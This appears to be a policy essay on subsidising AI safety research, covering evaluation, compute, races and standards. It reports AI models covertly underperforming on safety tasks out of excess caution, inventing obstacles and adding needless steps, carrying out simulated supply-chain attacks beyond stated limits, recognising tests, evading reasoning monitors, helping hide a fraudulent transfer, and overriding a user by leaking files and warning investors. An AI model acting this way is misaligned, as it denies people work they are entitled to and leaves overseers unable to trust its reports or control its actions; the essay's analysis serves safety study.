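UK AISI got the opposite result when it tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It sometimes continued after being told that anything not on a list was off limits. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

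A developer that published only the first result would badly mislead readers. One possible explanation is that OpenAI fixed the behaviour it had learned to look for. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to those in a test can reduce misbehaviour on that test without improving its results in a broader assessment. Subsidised evaluators who write their own tests are valuable because the developer can't prepare for those tests.

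Evaluation has also changed at least one important decision. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model did not stay reliably within its authorisation or describe its work accurately. This is about the clearest practical success of safety research in 2026.

But tests lose value when models recognise them. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that the testing group Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in GPT-6 Astra that it drew little reassurance from the results. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored about the same on most alignment tests while showing more of this awareness. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores under these conditions suggest OpenAI is losing ground.

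### What more money can and cannot buy

Money can't quickly produce experienced researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that a significant part of extra American government spending on research went into higher pay for people already in the field. A sudden subsidy for AI safety could also push up pay, especially as AI companies compete for the same people. The Alignment Project could not fund 41 shortlisted teams, which suggests that there is room for some growth now, but a much larger programme would have to train newcomers, which would take several years.

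Compute is easier to buy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments already subsidise access to compute in some sectors, and that it is easy to measure, so a funder can at least check how much a project used. Some useful experiments don't need much compute. Anthropic's advice examples, for example, contained only about 3 million tokens (fragments of words).

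Lack of access to frontier models may limit outside researchers more than lack of money or people. Anthropic could run its experiments because it had Claude's base model, its training systems and its reward data. A university can try similar methods on an open model, but it can't find out whether they work on the most capable closed models unless a company cooperates. A funder could make access a condition of any money it gives developers, and a law could require access from developers it doesn't fund.

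### Could AI do the research?

If skilled people are scarce, AI systems might do much of the research. Resolution, the research organisation with a grant of up to $160 million, plans to use them this way. OpenAI's November 2026 findings about GPT-6 Astra show what could go wrong.

On 20 August, OpenAI noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety projects without saying so. It added unnecessary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to measure sabotage by AI models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

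OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol completed essentially the same share of both.

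OpenAI removed several kinds of run to find out what lay behind the gap:

| Runs included | Gap between capabilities and safety tasks |
|---|---:|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the model wrote that it would hold back | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The most likely explanation is excessive caution, since safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as writing attacks or training another model to evade a monitor. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not establish the exact cause.

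Even if GPT-6 Astra has an innocent motive for underperforming, its silence could lead researchers to abandon a good method because they think it has failed. In Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the researcher Neel Nanda says an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most cases of this underperformance as misalignment.

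The gap could also weaken any rule that reserves compute for safety. If AI did all the research and the test reflected its ordinary work, a safety team with 25% of a company's compute would achieve only as much as a team with 15.6% and a fully cooperative model. Astra's real work may not show the same gap, but automated research could speed up capabilities more than safety even if a company divided its compute fairly.

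Anyone who funds automated safety research should therefore also pay for checks on it. Researchers could repeat important experiments with another company's model and regularly run paired tasks like OpenAI's. People should review a sample of the failures as well as the successes, because a false failure is easier to miss. These checks need skilled people, so automation would reduce the shortage of them but not end it.

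### Would companies do the work anyway?

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without a subsidy. Some safety research would happen anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally increases the provider's investment in safety. A government that subsidises this kind of work may get no additional research. A company can also relabel ordinary product testing as safety research, or take the public money and cut its own safety budget.

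Subsidies in other industries have led companies to relabel other spending as research. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled. Relabelling can therefore waste a lot of money, though most of the reported research was genuine.

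British evidence is more encouraging. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues compared companies just small enough to qualify for a generous research tax relief with slightly larger ones. The relief roughly doubled research spending among companies near the limit. They also obtained more patents, which merely relabelling other spending as research would not produce. But fairly small companies like these often struggle to raise money. Anthropic and OpenAI do not, so a tax credit would probably change their behaviour less.

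A subsidy can avoid much of the waste by funding people and topics that companies neglect. A university group studying deception in AI models, for example, has no sales budget to relabel as safety research. For developers, the subsidy would reward only spending above the fixed base described earlier, and auditors could check compute records along with the accounts. Some waste would remain, but a programme that pays for some research that would have happened anyway can still be worthwhile if the rest is valuable enough.

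### When safety research makes AI more powerful

Safety research can also improve capabilities, as training on human feedback did, so a safety grant can speed up the development it was meant to make safer. Gan's work on compute suggests that these spillovers make it harder to set a good rule in advance.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that researchers report how a method affects general capability as well as safety. For example, a method might halve a model's rate of deception while raising its scores in mathematics and coding. The safety gain could then come partly from greater intelligence, which makes some accidents less likely but also makes a hostile model more dangerous. The paper recommends research that improves safety more than ordinary progress would.

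A rule against funding any research that improves performance would be too broad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes research that makes safe designs perform better so that developers lose less by choosing them. For example, a model that reasons in readable English might be safer but 20% slower than one that reasons in a form nobody can read. Research that made the readable model equally fast would improve its performance and also remove a reason to use the unreadable one.

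A funder could therefore favour projects that help the safe design more than the unsafe one and that companies would not pay for themselves. Work on detecting hidden goals would usually meet both criteria, but general methods for making agents better at long tasks would usually meet neither, even if applicants called the work "reliability". Some projects will be hard to classify, and funders could restrict publication when the details would mostly help people build more powerful systems.

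### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Spillover is not the only way a subsidy can backfire. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer in a race buys compute and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance that it causes a disaster:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

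A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly more compute helps. The most important parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. "Safety" here means the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of no disaster.

When compute gets cheaper for a group of identical developers, they buy more of it for both purposes. Safety improves if θ is below α/β and gets worse if θ is above it. In the table's example, α and β are both 0.5, a developer starts with an 80% chance of no disaster, and its compute for both purposes quadruples. In the last column, only its safety compute quadruples.

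| θ | Chance of no disaster with four times as much compute for both | With four times as much compute for safety only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 85% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |

If more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, free compute is dangerous even when the developer keeps devoting the same share of its compute to safety. Compute that is actually used only for safety helps in every case considered, because it does not make the system more powerful.

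A subsidy of compute for safety research may not increase the total used for safety, because the developer can move its own compute to performance. Suppose a developer already uses 100 units for safety and a government gives it 40 more on the condition that they go to safety research. The developer could use the 40 units for safety and move 40 of its own to performance. Total safety compute would stay the same, and the subsidy would have the same effect as free compute for performance. To prevent this, the government has to require the developer to maintain its own use of compute for safety, or give the compute to researchers who don't compete in the race. Jensen and colleagues suggest contracts that exchange cheaper compute for a commitment to safety, but leave them for later research.

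The model also shows that the company that fears a disaster more is not always the better one to subsidise. Subsidising it can lead its rival to cut safety to keep up. In some cases, subsidising the less fearful company is better, because a comfortable lead allows it to be more careful. A very large subsidy to either company can make disaster extremely unlikely by ending the competition, but few governments would want to create a monopoly.

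These conclusions come from computer solutions for selected values, not general proofs, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. θ may also differ by type of safety. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, which suggests that models need not become less obedient as they improve. But Astra could evade monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to try. If more powerful models are generally harder to monitor, making compute cheap for everyone is a risky safety policy.

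### Safer systems in more places

A company that thinks its agents are safer will probably give them more work. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks, and a new method halves that rate. If companies then use agents for three times as many equally dangerous tasks, the number of accidents rises by half. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that seatbelts and other safety features can similarly encourage people to take more risks.

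Another version of this objection is that safety research could make an eventual failure worse. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the research to chalk that helps a climber grip the rock. If she is certain to fall eventually, the chalk only means that she falls from higher up. In the same way, fixing small faults might let companies keep developing AI until a much more powerful system fails catastrophically.

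This conclusion follows if failure is certain and safety measures merely delay it. Otherwise it depends on how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Suppose that without research a weak system is certain to fail and do 10 units of damage. With research, any failure would come later and do 100 units. Research then increases expected damage if the later failure is more than 10% likely, and reduces it if the failure is less likely than that.

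The comparison with chalk fits methods that only make failures less frequent better than it fits some other research. For example, UK AISI's test revealed more about Astra's faults and gave people reasons to slow down, and a better shutdown system could stop an agent after it starts to fail.

Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this reply, because faster safety progress in the model encourages companies to pace themselves. But when risk rises steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety, some racing is still possible even if safety advances almost as fast as companies can develop AI. A government worried about wider use should limit what agents may do as well as pay to make each one safer.

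### Whom does a controllable system obey?

A system that reliably follows orders is also more useful to a criminal or a dictator. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of surveillance, where fewer errors can mean more harm. A small group that controlled very powerful AI might no longer need soldiers or officials who could refuse an illegal order.

Lynch and colleagues tested a modest version of the problem. In a simulation, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 for help with its final payments to investors. The company's files recorded a $35,000 transfer to the founder. GPT-5.5 drafted a reply to an investor that left out the transfer, then removed the transfer from a spreadsheet when the founder called it outdated. It refused only when he asked it to invent board approval.

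In another run, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and, without telling the founder, sent information from his files to the company's lawyer. After he told it to stop, it warned the investors. A model that overrides its user whenever it suspects wrongdoing can be mistaken and is by definition harder to control, though many people would approve of GPT-5.5's choice.

A model asked to help with fraud is probably least dangerous if it openly refuses, because it then gives no help and leaves people to decide what to do about the fraud. Research can make models refuse more reliably, but the law has to determine who has the final say over a powerful system, for example by requiring several people to approve dangerous actions and requiring records that an outside body can inspect. Public money could pay for tools that enforce such limits on developers and governments as well as on ordinary users.

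An uncontrollable system would not protect people from dictators, because it could do great harm without a dictator directing it. The objection is therefore a good reason to divide control but a weak reason to avoid research on controllability.

### Would the research come too late?

Supporters of a pause doubt that research can catch up while companies keep building stronger models. Nate Soares of MIRI responded to the Astra findings by saying that such surprises show developers don't understand their systems and that "it's time to back off". The slow pace of public funding strengthens his case. The Alignment Project announced its first grants about seven months after it opened, and several companies released new frontier models in that time.

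In Gan's model, three racing companies complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common limit on their research would stretch it to 69 months. Three quarters of the danger during the race comes in the last three months, so a safety method that arrives two years late would be useless.

But the same model also shows that a pause helps only if it is used for safety research. A year of safety work at the starting rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. If safety knowledge did not grow, slower development would only expose people to each dangerous AI system for longer. The 36% figure comes from an assumed scenario, but the reasoning is sound.

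A pause and a subsidy support each other, because research funded now would mean more trained people and better tests are available during a later pause. Governments can start the subsidy first, since it requires no agreement between rival companies or countries. However, supporters of a subsidy should not present it as a reason to reject limits on the speed of AI development, because more grants will not make it safe to continue if models become dangerous before the methods to control them exist.

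### Does a subsidy need a standard?

Research can supply the tests that a standard against loss of control still lacks. *AuditBench* shows that a tool that finds hidden behaviour in one kind of model may fail on another. A legal standard should therefore require success on several kinds of model, including some that the developer has not seen. Otherwise companies could spend heavily on passing a test without making anyone safer.

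A standard would give companies a reason to use results that make their models safer without making them easier to sell. OpenAI chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad result, but it or another company could choose differently under greater competitive pressure.

A badly designed standard could make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak rule for the second company alone can reduce overall safety, plausibly because the developer leaves more of the safety work to its customer. Suitable rules for both companies hold each to its share of that work, and can improve performance as well as safety. This is a reason to regulate frontier AI developers as well as the hospitals and banks that use their models.

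A standard also has to become stricter as research makes safety cheaper. Suppose a rule allows one serious unauthorised action in 1,000 test runs, and publicly funded research halves the cost of meeting it. A developer could keep the same failure rate and spend the savings on making its model more powerful, in which case taxpayers would have funded faster development. If the limit fell to one in 2,000 when the new method became available, the public would get some of the benefit as safety. Regulators could review the limit every year and give developers a few months to adopt methods that independent tests had shown to work.

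Subsidised safety research can be useful even before a binding standard exists. It trains researchers, gives governments independent evidence and produces methods that careful companies can adopt at once. But companies are most likely to ignore the findings that cost the most to act on, so a large public programme would lose much of its value without such a standard.
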